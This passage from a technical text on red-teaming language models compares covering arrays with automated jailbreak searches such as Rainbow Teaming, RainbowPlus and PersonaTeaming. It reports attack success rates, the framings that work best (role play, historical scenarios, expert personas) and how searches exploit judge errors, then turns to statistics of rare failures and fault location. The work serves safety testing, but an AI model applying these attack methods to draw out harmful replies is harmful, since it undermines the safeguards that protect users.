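RACC also depends on the 100 prompts used to find the concepts. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues took those prompts from only two risk categories. Test sets from two other categories then scored 34% lower on the compositional measures than test sets from the same two. If a tester leaves a kind of harm out of the initial prompts, RACC may therefore measure coverage of that harm poorly, much as attribute coverage leaves out any attribute missing from the input model.

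The method requires access to the model's internal states, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. The gaps it finds are also harder to fill than gaps in attribute coverage. A tester who learns that no prompt combines a nurse with English can write one, but may not know what to write for a missing pair of statistical directions, because a direction need not match any idea a person could name.

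### When one prompt is enough to count

A serious weakness of attribute coverage is that it counts a combination as covered once a single prompt has the matching labels, regardless of how the prompt is worded or whether the labels are correct. For example, ASTRAL's harmless question about preventing cruelty to animals would cover the pair "animal abuse, question", although it might add little to coverage as measured by RACC.

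Small labelling errors can remove many combinations from an efficient test set. In the 100-row array for the five-attribute example, each pairing of risk category and attack style has exactly one prompt. If 5% of the category labels and 5% of the style labels are wrong, independently of each other, about 10% of the pairings lose their only prompt, but the reported coverage remains 100%.

Coverage also ignores wording, even when every label is correct. Adding ten prompts with the same attribute values as an existing prompt doesn't change the score, whether they are near-copies or worded differently, though the differently worded prompts would reveal much more about the model.

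A team can make the score more informative by counting a combination as covered only when it has several prompts, such as three written independently. With 459 random prompts from the five-attribute grid, about 99% of the pairings of category and style appear at least once, but only 84% appear at least three times. The right threshold depends on how often the model fails.

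## How Rainbow Teaming's archive relates to a covering array

A covering array needs only one prompt for each combination, whether or not that prompt is good at making the model fail. Rainbow Teaming, the automated search by Samvelyan and colleagues, instead keeps rewriting the prompt for each pair of risk category and attack style until the model fails or the budget runs out. It stores the best prompt found so far for each pair in a grid called an archive.

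A full archive of this kind covers every pair of attribute values, as a pairwise array does. For two attributes, the archive and the array are the same size. With more attributes, the archive soon becomes far larger, and a result in one of its cells means something different from a result in an array row.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills its archive

Rainbow Teaming adapts MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it looks for many good solutions that differ in ways the user has chosen, rather than a single best one. Those differences form the axes of a grid, and each cell holds at most one solution. According to *DEI* (2026), the algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it and evaluates the result. It stores the new solution if the matching cell is empty or if the new solution is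 better than the one already there.

Samvelyan and colleagues used prompts as the solutions and had a language model make the changes. Their axes were ten risk categories and ten attack styles, which gives 100 cells. Each round of the search has seven steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random. This is the parent.
2. Pick a cell for the new prompt, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
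3. Have a language model, the mutator, rewrite the parent for the new cell's risk category, then rewrite the result for its attack style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too similar to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
6. If the cell is empty, store the new prompt there.
7. If the cell already has a prompt, ask a judge which of the two prompts drew the more harmful reply, and keep that prompt.

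For example, the search might turn a role-play prompt about planning a crime into a misspelled prompt about fraud. In step 7, the judge receives only the two replies and compares them several times, with the order swapped, because a reply's position can affect a language model's choice. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model served as both mutator and judge.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search for 2,000 rounds. At the listed batch size of 32, this would have produced up to 64,000 new prompts, or an average of 640 per cell. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a batch size of 16 for most experiments, which would halve both numbers.) GPT-4 then judged the replies to the 100 prompts left in each archive. It rated the replies unsafe for about 92% of the prompts on small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and for 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are old, so these rates are mainly of historical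 interest.

These rates also differ from the attack success rate of an ordinary test set, because the search had already discarded the less effective prompts. A rate of 92% means the search found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 pairs. It doesn't measure how many of the other 64,000 prompts worked.

The search benefits from moving prompts between cells. Samvelyan and colleagues tested one version in which the mutator wrote every prompt from scratch and another in which it could only rewrite a prompt within the same cell. Both did worse than the full method. A prompt that works for one kind of harm is apparently a good starting point for others.

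The overlap between categories and styles also creates a problem for coverage, because a very effective prompt can spread to many cells with little change. Removing the filter in step 4 raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised the prompts' similarity from 0.42 to 0.79 on a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording. An archive can therefore have every cell filled while many cells contain nearly the same prompt under different labels.

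MAP-Elites normally examines a new solution to determine which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming instead treats the new prompt as belonging to the cell chosen in step 2. Samvelyan and colleagues did this partly because a classifier could put prompts in the wrong cell. One of their two evaluators, Llama Guard, counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful in the cell's risk category, which gives some check on the risk label. They report no similar check on attack style.

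### Counting cells and prompts

A full ten-by-ten archive contains each pair of risk category and attack style exactly once, so it is both the full grid and the smallest possible covering array of strength 2 for those two attributes.

The original archive is much less informative about the five-attribute example, because it doesn't track persona, language or format. Suppose all 100 prompts were questions in English from a student. They would cover the 100 pairs of category and style, but only 63 of the other 498 pairs. Pairwise coverage would be 163 out of 598, or 27%, even though every cell of the archive would be full.

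Giving the archive five axes would increase it to 24,000 cells. The 64,000 prompts that gave each cell of the original archive an average of 640 tries would then give each cell fewer than three on average. A pairwise array of the same five attributes would need only 100 prompts.

As a design between these two, the team could keep ten separate archives, one for each pair of the five attributes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a method that Samvelyan and colleagues propose.

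| Design | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One archive with five attributes | The best prompt found for every full combination | 24,000 cells |
| Ten archives with two attributes each | The best prompt found for every pair | 598 cells |
| Pairwise covering array | At least one prompt for every pair | 100 prompts |

Fewer than 598 prompts can fill the 598 cells, because each prompt contains ten pairs and can fill one cell in every archive. If the team starts with the 100-row covering array, those prompts fill all 598 cells before the search begins. The search then compares each new prompt with the current prompts in its ten cells, and the new prompt can replace any that it beats.

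In Rainbow Teaming's version of the contest, this would require the judge to make up to ten comparisons for each new prompt. Scoring each reply numerically would take less work, since the same score could be used in every contest.

A more serious problem is that each archive fixes only two attributes, so the search can choose whatever works best for the other three. If role play is much more effective than any other style, the strongest prompts for most pairs of persona and language, such as a nurse writing in French, will probably use it. Someone looking at that archive might conclude that the model is weak against nurses and against French, when the failures are due to role play.

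The team can avoid this mistake by keeping the results of the original 100 prompts separate. The search did not influence those prompts, so they give a fairer comparison of personas and languages, although one prompt per pair of category and style is still very little data. The team would then use the archives only to find the worst case for each pair.

### What a cell's result means

An archive and a covering array can contain the same combination and still support different conclusions about it.

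| Result for a combination | In a covering array | In Rainbow Teaming's archive |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The array is incomplete | No new prompt for this cell got past the similarity filter |
| A prompt with a safe reply | One prompt did not work | The search has not found a prompt that works |
| A prompt with an unsafe reply | A prompt worked without any search | The search found at least one prompt that works |

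Rainbow Teaming keeps the first prompt to reach an empty cell even if the model's reply is safe, so a cell left empty means that no prompt reached it, not that the model resisted every attack. The paper also searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, with topic, question word and length as the three axes. The search filled 97% of the cells. A version that wrote each question from scratch filled 90%, and many of the gaps were among short questions, which the generator had trouble writing. With a covering array, testers would notice this problem when they tried to write the prompt for a row.

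A safe reply is usually stronger evidence in an archive than in an array, because the mutator may have written hundreds of prompts for that reply's cell by the end of the search, and step 2 focuses on cells where no prompt has worked. But these prompts are not independent tests, since they come from the same mutator and often from the same parents. A mutator that is bad at slang could make the model seem safe against slang.

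The benefit of searching is clearest in an experiment with a retrained model. Samvelyan and colleagues produced 15 archives of prompts that target a Llama 2 model, used 12 to train the model to refuse, and kept three for testing. After the retraining, the attack success rate on the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached a success rate of 39%. The 300 test prompts covered every pair of category and style three times, yet anyone who had only those prompts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

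The fixed prompts may have been unusually easy for the retrained model because they came from the same process as its training data. An independently written covering array might have exposed more failures, but it would still have included only one or a few prompts for each pair, so it could have missed the wording that causes a failure.

Archives are less suitable for comparing models, because the success rates depend on which model the search was attacking. Samvelyan and colleagues took the prompts the search had found for one model and tried them on others, with four replies to each prompt. The prompts found for Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral but only 1% on Llama 2. A tester who used them to compare the two models would think Llama 2 was almost perfectly safe. Yet the prompts found for Llama 2 succeeded 95% of the time on Llama 2 and 64% on Mistral. A team that writes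 a covering array's prompts without looking at any model's replies can give every model the same test.

The search can also end up with the easiest request in a broad category. A cell for fraud and role play is successful if any fraud request works, however mild. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues kept the ten attack styles but replaced the ten risk categories with 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench dataset. Of the resulting 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard classified 66 as successful and the dataset's own classifier eight, though each prompt had four chances to draw a harmful reply. The comparison is rough because success was defined more narrowly than in the main experiment and the search may have spent less effort on each cell. Still, a success rate above 90% for broad categories doesn't mean that most specific requests within them would work.

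Finally, a search can end up favoring prompts whose replies the judge scores wrongly. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a version that kept whichever prompt got the higher Llama Guard score, instead of asking a judge to compare the replies. Its success rate went up according to Llama Guard and down according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had found replies that Llama Guard wrongly scored as unsafe. In a cybersecurity experiment, the automated judges counted all the prompts in the final archives as successful, while human experts agreed on 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model. The judge used with a covering array also makes mistakes, but the method doesn't favor prompts that lead to them.

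A team that runs a search should record every prompt it tries, including those it rejects. The final archive keeps only the winning prompt for each cell, so readers can't tell from it whether success was typical of that combination of attributes or came from one lucky prompt among hundreds. The full record gives at least a rough idea of how often prompts with that combination succeed.

### Later versions of the archive

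*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds what it calls a third dimension to the archive, a memory that gives the mutator cues for writing better prompts. This memory doesn't describe a property of the prompts, as language or persona would, so it adds no combinations to cover. The paper reports an attack success rate of 74%, "20% higher than the baseline", but its summary doesn't specify whether this means 20 percentage points. It also reports that the prompts were 6% more diverse than Rainbow Teaming's on one index and 3% more diverse on another.

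*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the two original axes but lets each cell hold any number of prompts. A judge estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe, and the prompt enters the archive if that probability is above 0.6. The search no longer has to compare prompts with one another, so it can score many at once.

This rule changes the meaning of an empty cell. In Rainbow Teaming, the first prompt tried in an empty cell fills it, however low its score. In RainbowPlus, a cell may stay empty after many attempts because none scored high enough. A reader can't tell such a cell from one the search never tried unless the team also recorded the attempts.

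Dang and colleagues tested both methods on four small models, starting from six sets of harmful questions. The table shows the results for one of those sets, Do-Not-Answer.

| Model | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, all stored prompts | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 71% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 79% | 91% |
| Ministral 8B | 54% | 87% | 96% |

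The last column is the fairest comparison with Rainbow Teaming, since both keep one prompt per cell. On Ministral, RainbowPlus produced an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The paper's summary gives the 10,418 figure alongside the 96% success rate, but that rate is for the version with one prompt per cell. The success rate for the larger set was 87%.

The baseline rates are much lower than the rates Samvelyan and colleagues reported, which reached about 90% even on the harder models. Dang and colleagues used different models, half as many rounds and a different mutator with only 3 billion parameters, so their baseline may not show how well Rainbow Teaming can do. They also used a small Llama Guard model to guide RainbowPlus and a larger one to measure its success. If the two Llama Guard models make similar mistakes, RainbowPlus may have gained from exploiting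 them.

The 10,418 prompts cover no more pairs than 100 prompts could, but they include about 100 wordings for each pair. The best prompts scored about the same on diversity as Rainbow Teaming's on three models and slightly lower on Gemma.

An archive can also be used to score prompts from another source. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains language models to write varied attacks, then sorts the results into a grid of risk categories and attack styles. Classifiers assign each prompt to a cell after it is written, so its position doesn't depend on what the generator was asked to do. This helps with the problem of unchecked labels, provided the classifiers are accurate.

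The paper reports two scores, coverage and QD-Score. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, which equals pairwise coverage when the archive has two attributes. QD-Score is the sum of the toxicity of the replies across all cells. It rises with both the number of filled cells and the toxicity of their replies, so it can't replace coverage. For example, in a 100-cell archive, filling 50 cells with a toxicity of 0.8 each gives the same total of 40 as filling all 100 with a toxicity of 0.4 each, but covers only half the pairs.

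*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used an archive with three attributes: six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six bands of prompt length. The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells (17%). But for most of the models it had a budget of about 900 prompts (30 in each of 30 generations), enough to try every cell four times.

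Many of the cells may have been impossible to fill. Every prompt contained the same short placeholder request, so the strategy and encoding probably determined most of the prompt's length. Mitra's 17% is a share of all 216 cells, with no constraints to exclude the impossible ones, so it may understate how thorough the search was.

Thirty-six well-chosen prompts would also be enough to cover every pair of values for three attributes with six values each. Mitra doesn't report which pairs the 36 cells cover, only that each model's archive had at least ten combinations of strategy and encoding. The study is a weak test of the models themselves because it judged responses with a simple search for refusal phrases. Mitra's prompts could also have a persona, but persona was not one of the archive's axes.

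*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are. This could find kinds of attack that nobody thought to list. But without a list of possible combinations, a tester can't say what share of them the prompts cover unless they label the prompts with attributes afterwards.

### Personas that change the prompt but not the archive

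In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) chose to use the writer's persona to guide mutation, although it would be a natural third axis for Rainbow Teaming. They gave the mutator a description of a person and had it rewrite prompts as that person might, while keeping RainbowPlus's changes of category and style. They argue that a persona is more than another value to list, because a description can influence a prompt's tone, motive and setting all at once.

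They tried four fixed personas. Two were people with a reason to misuse the model, whom they call red-teaming experts, and two were ordinary users. They also had a language model invent a new persona to suit each prompt, and keep it if it seemed to fit at least as well as the current one. The table gives averages over six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. A higher diversity score means the prompts share fewer words.

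| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, whether they were fixed or invented during the search. Fixed experts made the prompts slightly less diverse, while invented personas increased diversity for both experts and ordinary users. Fixed personas of ordinary users did no better than using no persona.

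The results depend on the model under test. An earlier version of the work, *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-4o, with 2,000 prompts for each condition. Both fixed ordinary users did slightly better than the baseline, at 13% compared with 11%. That advantage disappeared in the average over six models.

The earlier version also tested invented personas without RainbowPlus's changes of category and style. Invented experts succeeded 16% of the time on their own and 23% with those changes, while RainbowPlus without personas succeeded 11% of the time. So changing the original two attributes still helped when an expert persona was used.

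The personas' contribution is harder to determine. The most successful one, the historical revisionist, set requests in the past. But "historical scenario" is already one of the ten attack styles, and the words most typical of RainbowPlus's successful prompts without a persona included "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era". The persona may have worked largely by adding an effective attack style to prompts in every cell. If so, a tester who listed persona and style as separate attributes would have trouble separating their effects.

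Invented personas make it even harder to tell why a prompt succeeded, because the language model picks each one to suit the prompt. A "copyright violator", for example, would probably appear mostly with requests about copyright. If those prompts succeeded often, the reason could be the persona, the topic or the match between them. A covering array would pair each persona with every allowed risk category, including those that don't suit it.

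Making persona an axis would keep each persona's results separate. With the four fixed personas and "no persona", RainbowPlus's ten-by-ten archive would grow from 100 cells to 500. The experiments already include a run for each of these five conditions, so the researchers could combine the five archives into one. The published averages don't show which personas worked with which categories or styles. A pairwise array for the same three attributes would still need only 100 prompts.

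### Searching for the test set itself

In all of this work, the archive stores individual prompts. An archive can also store whole test sets, and the search then tries to improve their coverage. Researchers have done this for software product lines, families of programs built from a shared list of optional features. The Linux kernel is one example, since people can include or leave out thousands of parts. Each test is one allowed selection of features, and there are often too many combinations for a generator to list.

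*Bypassing the Combinatorial Explosion* (2012) describes a search for a fixed number of configurations that are as different from one another as possible. The search doesn't count combinations, but assumes that a more varied set will also contain more of them. For Linux, a set of 1,000 configurations covered about 91% of all six-way combinations. Comparing configurations takes the same amount of work at any strength, so the method can be used at high strengths that an ordinary generator couldn't handle.

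In *Automated Test Suite Generation for Software Product Lines*, Xiang and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to the same problem. One axis of their archive can be the number of tests in a set, and the score can be the set's t-way coverage. The cell for 30 tests, for instance, would hold the set of 30 that covers the most combinations. The search therefore produces test sets of different sizes, and the tester can see how much coverage each additional test adds. Xiang and colleagues report promising results on realistic and artificial product lines.

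Some theory supports using MAP-Elites in this way. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) studies set cover, the problem of choosing a few sets that together contain every item on a list. It proves that MAP-Elites gets about as close to the best answer as any fast method can guarantee, while a simpler evolutionary algorithm can take exponentially long. Building a covering array is a set-cover problem in which the items are the required combinations and each possible test is the set of combinations it contains. The proof should therefore be relevant to covering arrays, though greedy generators such as AETG already have their own guarantee.

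For most prompt models, PICT or ACTS would be simpler, because the arrays are small and writing and judging the prompts takes far more work than generating the rows. Xiang and colleagues' approach could still help a team that can't run a complete array. In the five-attribute example, an archive with a cell for each number of prompts up to 100 would show how much coverage the team loses by stopping early. A set of 60 prompts could cover at most 518 of the 598 pairs, or 87%, because it can contain at most 60 pairs from any two attributes.

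## Analysing results when the same prompt fails only sometimes

A language model may fail on only some of the prompts that contain a harmful pair of values, so covering each pair once is not enough. The team needs more prompts to notice the problem and a different kind of analysis to work out which values cause it.

### How many runs it takes to see a failure

A run here means sending one prompt to the model once and judging the reply. If a combination fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs expose at least one failure is:

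1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate of the combination | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

When the failure rate p is low, the number of runs needed is roughly 3/p. A clean result doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a combination that fails 3% of the time has a 17% chance of passing 59 runs in a row.

If a particular pairing of risk category and attack style fails 5% of the time, running the 100-row array for the five-attribute example once has a 5% chance of exposing the failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs per row, or 5,900 in total.

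In practice, a model's replies to the same prompt can vary enough to change a test's result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not make the replies identical. At that setting, one model gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73% of requests, and another for only 18%.

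Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because for one of the models the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 about 95% of the time. This standard is too weak for red-teaming. If a model complies with a harmful request in two of 20 runs, the majority label is still "refusal", but an attacker can try again. Larsen calculated that an attacker would typically need about two tries for the pairings of request and model that produced full compliance at least once. These were only 13% of all pairings, and 20 runs would often miss requests with very low compliance rates.

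### Repeating a prompt or writing a new one

The formula assumes independent runs. A team can get more runs by resending the same prompt or by writing new prompts with the same attribute values. Suppose a combination has an average failure rate of 5%. This could mean that every wording fails 5% of the time, or that 5% of wordings always fail and the rest never do. Sending one prompt 59 times has a 95% chance of finding a failure in the first case but only a 5% chance in the second. Sending 59 independently written prompts once each has a 95% chance in both cases.

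New prompts are also better for estimating a failure rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score, which measures how much the average would change if someone repeated the whole test. With only prompts and repeats as sources of variation, it reduces to:

variance = B/N + W/(N × R)

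The variance of the average result across all replies is B/N + W/(NR), where B is the variance between prompts, W is the variance between repeats of one prompt, N is the number of prompts and R is the number of repeats per prompt. Extra repeats reduce only the second term. If B and W are equal, running 60 prompts once each gives a variance of 2B/60. Running three prompts 20 times each produces the same number of replies but gives a variance of 21B/60, which is over ten times as large.

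In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions and then for new wordings.

The importance of repeating a prompt depends on what the team measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of replies to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models' scores for a robot's progress on a task had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the instruction stayed the same and 0.52 across paraphrases. Neither result concerns refusals, so a red team should run a small pilot to measure how much refusals vary between repeats and between prompts.

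Repeats are still useful when the question is about one prompt, such as whether a fix worked. They also save money if writing and checking a prompt costs much more than running it.

### What judge errors do to rare failures

ASTRAL's judge wrongly flagged 2% of safe replies in its developers' test. At that rate, 100 safe replies would produce about two false failures, with an 87% chance of at least one. In a sparse array, where some pairs of attribute values appear in only one prompt, each false failure looks like a dangerous combination.

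Repeated runs make this worse if the team counts a combination as harmful whenever the judge flags any of its replies. A completely safe combination has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this rule as standard practice and recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead. Only 22% of flags in its sample were correct. At that rate, a request would need about ten flagged replies for a 92% chance that at least one was real, even if judge errors were independent. When there are few flags, it is simpler for a person to read all the flagged replies.

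Judges also miss failures, which raises the number of runs needed. If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies, a 5% failure rate appears as 4.5%, and the number of runs needed rises from 59 to 66. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge for systems that handle transactions over several messages recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge caught only a fifth of harmful replies, the team would need 299 runs.

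A team that knows its judge's error rates can correct an overall failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which is equivalent to:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the judge flags 6% of replies and has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimated true rate is (6 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 4.5%. If it flags only 1%, the formula gives a negative number, because false alarms alone should have produced more flags. *Catching One in Five* adds that a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the replies, since the judge may be unable to detect that kind of failure.

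*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse. If a developer will accept a true failure rate of 5%, this judge should flag at most 2% + 0.88 × 5% = 6.4% of replies.

The correction works only if the error rates it uses for the judge hold for the prompts being tested. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one classifier correctly judged 45% of replies to plain requests for one model and up to 58% for another, on a sample where guessing would get half right. If accuracy also varies between combinations of prompt attributes, the judge's errors can create an apparent interaction, for example if false alarms occur mainly on role play in Swahili.

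Using several judges helps with some of these problems. Messing found that differences in strictness between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in a safety score. Averaging over three judges and three versions of their instructions roughly halved the standard error, but required nine times as many judgements. Averaging also does not remove errors that the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but consistently disagreed with people.

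### When a combination is worse than its parts

An interaction is the part of a combination's failure rate that the team cannot predict from the separate effects of its values. The prediction depends on how the team combines those effects. Suppose a model fails on 2% of plain requests in English, 10% of role-play requests in English, 8% of plain requests in Swahili, and 40% of role-play requests in Swahili.

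| Way of combining the two effects | Calculation | Predicted rate | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the increases | 2% + 8 points + 6 points | 16% | 24 points |
| Multiply the odds | 0.0204 × 5.44 × 4.26 = odds of 0.473 | 32% | 8 points |
| Multiply the rates | 2% × 5 × 4 | 40% | 0 points |

The odds are the number of failures per success, so a 2% failure rate means odds of 2/98, or 0.0204. Role play multiplies these odds by 5.44 and Swahili by 4.26.

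The same four rates therefore show a large interaction, a modest one or none, depending on the scale. The direction can also change, as it does when the failure rate is 2% with neither attribute, 20% with each alone and 50% with both. Adding the two increases predicts 38% for the combination, so the observed 50% is worse than expected. Multiplying the odds predicts 75%, so 50% is better than expected. Any claim that two attributes interact has to state the scale.

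Adding the attributes' separate effects is the natural choice for a team that wants to know how many extra harmful replies a combination causes. Most regression models for yes/no results multiply odds instead, partly because multiplied odds never give a predicted failure rate above 100%.

The size of each effect also depends on how it is defined. Role play adds 8 points in English and 32 in Swahili, so its main effect, the average over the two languages, is 20 points. Many experimenters define the interaction as half the difference between those increases, which is 12 points instead of 24.

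*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures the effects of format, persona and urgency in isolation, adds them to the baseline, and subtracts the total from the result with all three. It calls the remainder a three-way interaction. But the remainder also includes any interaction between two attributes, such as one between format and persona that occurs whether or not the request is urgent. To isolate the three-way interaction, the calculation has to subtract the interactions of each pair as well.

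Small samples make interactions hard to detect. With 100 independently written prompts for each of the four kinds in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point interaction runs from about 11 to 37 points. With 20 prompts of each kind, it runs from about −5 to 53, so the team could not rule out that the two effects simply add. On the odds scale, even 100 prompts of each kind are far too few to show whether the interaction raises or lowers the odds. The estimate is that it multiplies them by 1.4, with an interval from about 0.2 to 8.

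### Finding the responsible combination

A failing test with five attributes has 31 possible causes: five single values, ten pairs, ten triples, five 4-way combinations and the full set. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, as Kampel assumes, every test that contains the combination triggering the failure will fail, so passing tests can rule out many of the possible causes. Changhai Nie and Hareton Leung call the triggering combination a minimal failure-causing schema. A schema fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, such as "role play, any persona, any language, letter".

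Suppose that schema describes a deterministic fault, and the team runs the nine-row table from the start. Only row 2 (role play, nurse, French, letter) fails, which gives 15 candidate causes. The passing rows rule out the four single values, because each also appears in at least one of those rows. But every pair occurs exactly once in the table, so the six pairs in row 2 remain, along with the four triples and the full set, leaving 11 possible causes.

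Changing one attribute at a time narrows this down with four more tests:

| New test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **misspellings**, nurse, French, letter | pass | The failure needs role play |
| role play, **student**, French, letter | fail | It does not need the nurse |
| role play, nurse, **English**, letter | fail | It does not need French |
| role play, nurse, French, **question** | pass | It needs the letter |

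A further test with role play, a student, English and a letter would confirm the answer. The method can go wrong if a new value introduces another fault. It also goes wrong if the original test contains two separate causes, such as role play combined with a letter, and a nurse combined with French. Changing any one value leaves the other cause in place, so all four new tests fail and no attribute seems necessary.

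This method is adaptive because the team chooses new tests after seeing the first results. A non-adaptive method fixes every test in advance, which suits a team that has to commission all its prompts at once. Charles Colbourn and Daniel McClary introduced locating arrays and detecting arrays for this purpose.

In a locating array for a single faulty pair, no two pairs appear in exactly the same set of tests. The pattern of failures therefore identifies the pair. For three attributes with two values each, six tests are enough:

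| Test | Attack style | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | role play | English | letter |
| B | role play | French | question |
| C | role play | French | letter |
| D | misspellings | English | question |
| E | misspellings | English | letter |
| F | misspellings | French | question |

If B and C fail, the cause is role play with French. If A and C fail, it is role play with a letter, and if only C fails, it is French with a letter. Each of the other nine pairs has its own pattern of failures. A covering array needs only four tests here, but each test contains three pairs that appear in no other test, so a failure leaves three possible causes.

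A detecting array is stricter. Every harmless pair must appear in at least one test without the faulty pair, so that test passes. As *Disjoint spread systems and fault location* (2021) explains, the team then only has to list the combinations that appear solely in failed tests. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) add in *Constrained Detecting Arrays* that such an array never clears a faulty combination, even if there are more faults than expected. In their example of a shopping app with 72 possible tests, the covering array has 13 tests, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24.

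Any covering array of strength 3 can also serve as a detecting array for one faulty pair. In the five-attribute example, such an array would contain at least 800 prompts.

All these methods can go wrong if a test with the harmful combination passes by chance. Suppose role play in French fails half the time in the six-test example. Four outcomes are then equally likely, each with a 25% chance. If B and C both fail, the team correctly identifies role play in French. If only C fails, the results point to French with a letter, and if only B fails, they point to role play with a question. In the fourth outcome, no test fails. The team is therefore twice as likely to identify the wrong pair as the right one.

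Repeating the tests helps if all the wordings behave alike. With five runs of each test, the chance that B and C both fail at least once rises to 94%. If the failure rate is 10%, the team needs 29 runs of each test, 174 in total, to reach 91%. But in 174 runs, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about three safe replies, and each false alarm could change the pattern.

When the same prompt fails only sometimes, it is better to compare failure rates than single results. If the original values fail 40% of the time and changing one of them lowers the rate to 10%, about 32 prompts of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing five attributes this way takes 192 prompts, with 32 for the original values and 32 for each of the five changes.

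### Why a small covering array misleads about effects

A team that has run a covering array may be tempted to calculate the failure rate for each value and rank them. The nine-row table shows the danger. Suppose role play with a letter fails 40% of the time and everything else fails 2% of the time. Even if the team measures every row's rate perfectly, row 2 raises the average for all four of its values:

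| Value | Average rate in the nine rows | Average rate in the full grid of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Letter | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Nurse | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| French | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| Student | 2.0% | 6.2% |

In the nine rows, the model appears to fail more often with the nurse persona and with French, but in the full grid the failure rate is the same for every persona and every language. The nine-row design mixes the effect of one attribute with that of another, which statisticians call confounding. Running the same nine rows more times would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error.

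In the five-attribute example, the smallest pairwise array also has too few rows to estimate the baseline, every main effect and every pairwise interaction. A model with all of these has 1 + 34 + 452 = 487 coefficients, so it needs at least 487 different rows, and the array has only 100.

Many covering arrays are also unbalanced. In the 100-row array built earlier, two of the languages appear in 20 rows each and the other six in ten each. Imbalance often does little harm to estimates of main effects but weakens estimates for particular pairs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes an experiment with eight attributes and 167 runs, in which some combinations had one run and others seven. It reports that the design was still 99% as efficient as a fuller comparison design for estimating main effects, but estimated some interactions much less precisely than others.

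### Balanced designs and mixed models

A balanced fractional factorial design tests only part of the full grid but uses every pair of values equally often. It needs many prompts when attributes have many values. In the five-attribute example, it needs at least 1,200, because the total must be a multiple of the number of value pairs for every two attributes.

Balance takes far fewer tests if the team compares only two values of each attribute. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses such a design to study five optional features of small language models. It tests 16 of the 32 possible on/off combinations, those with an odd number of features switched on. For any two features, each pair of settings appears in four of the 16 versions, and the experiment can separate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions from one another.

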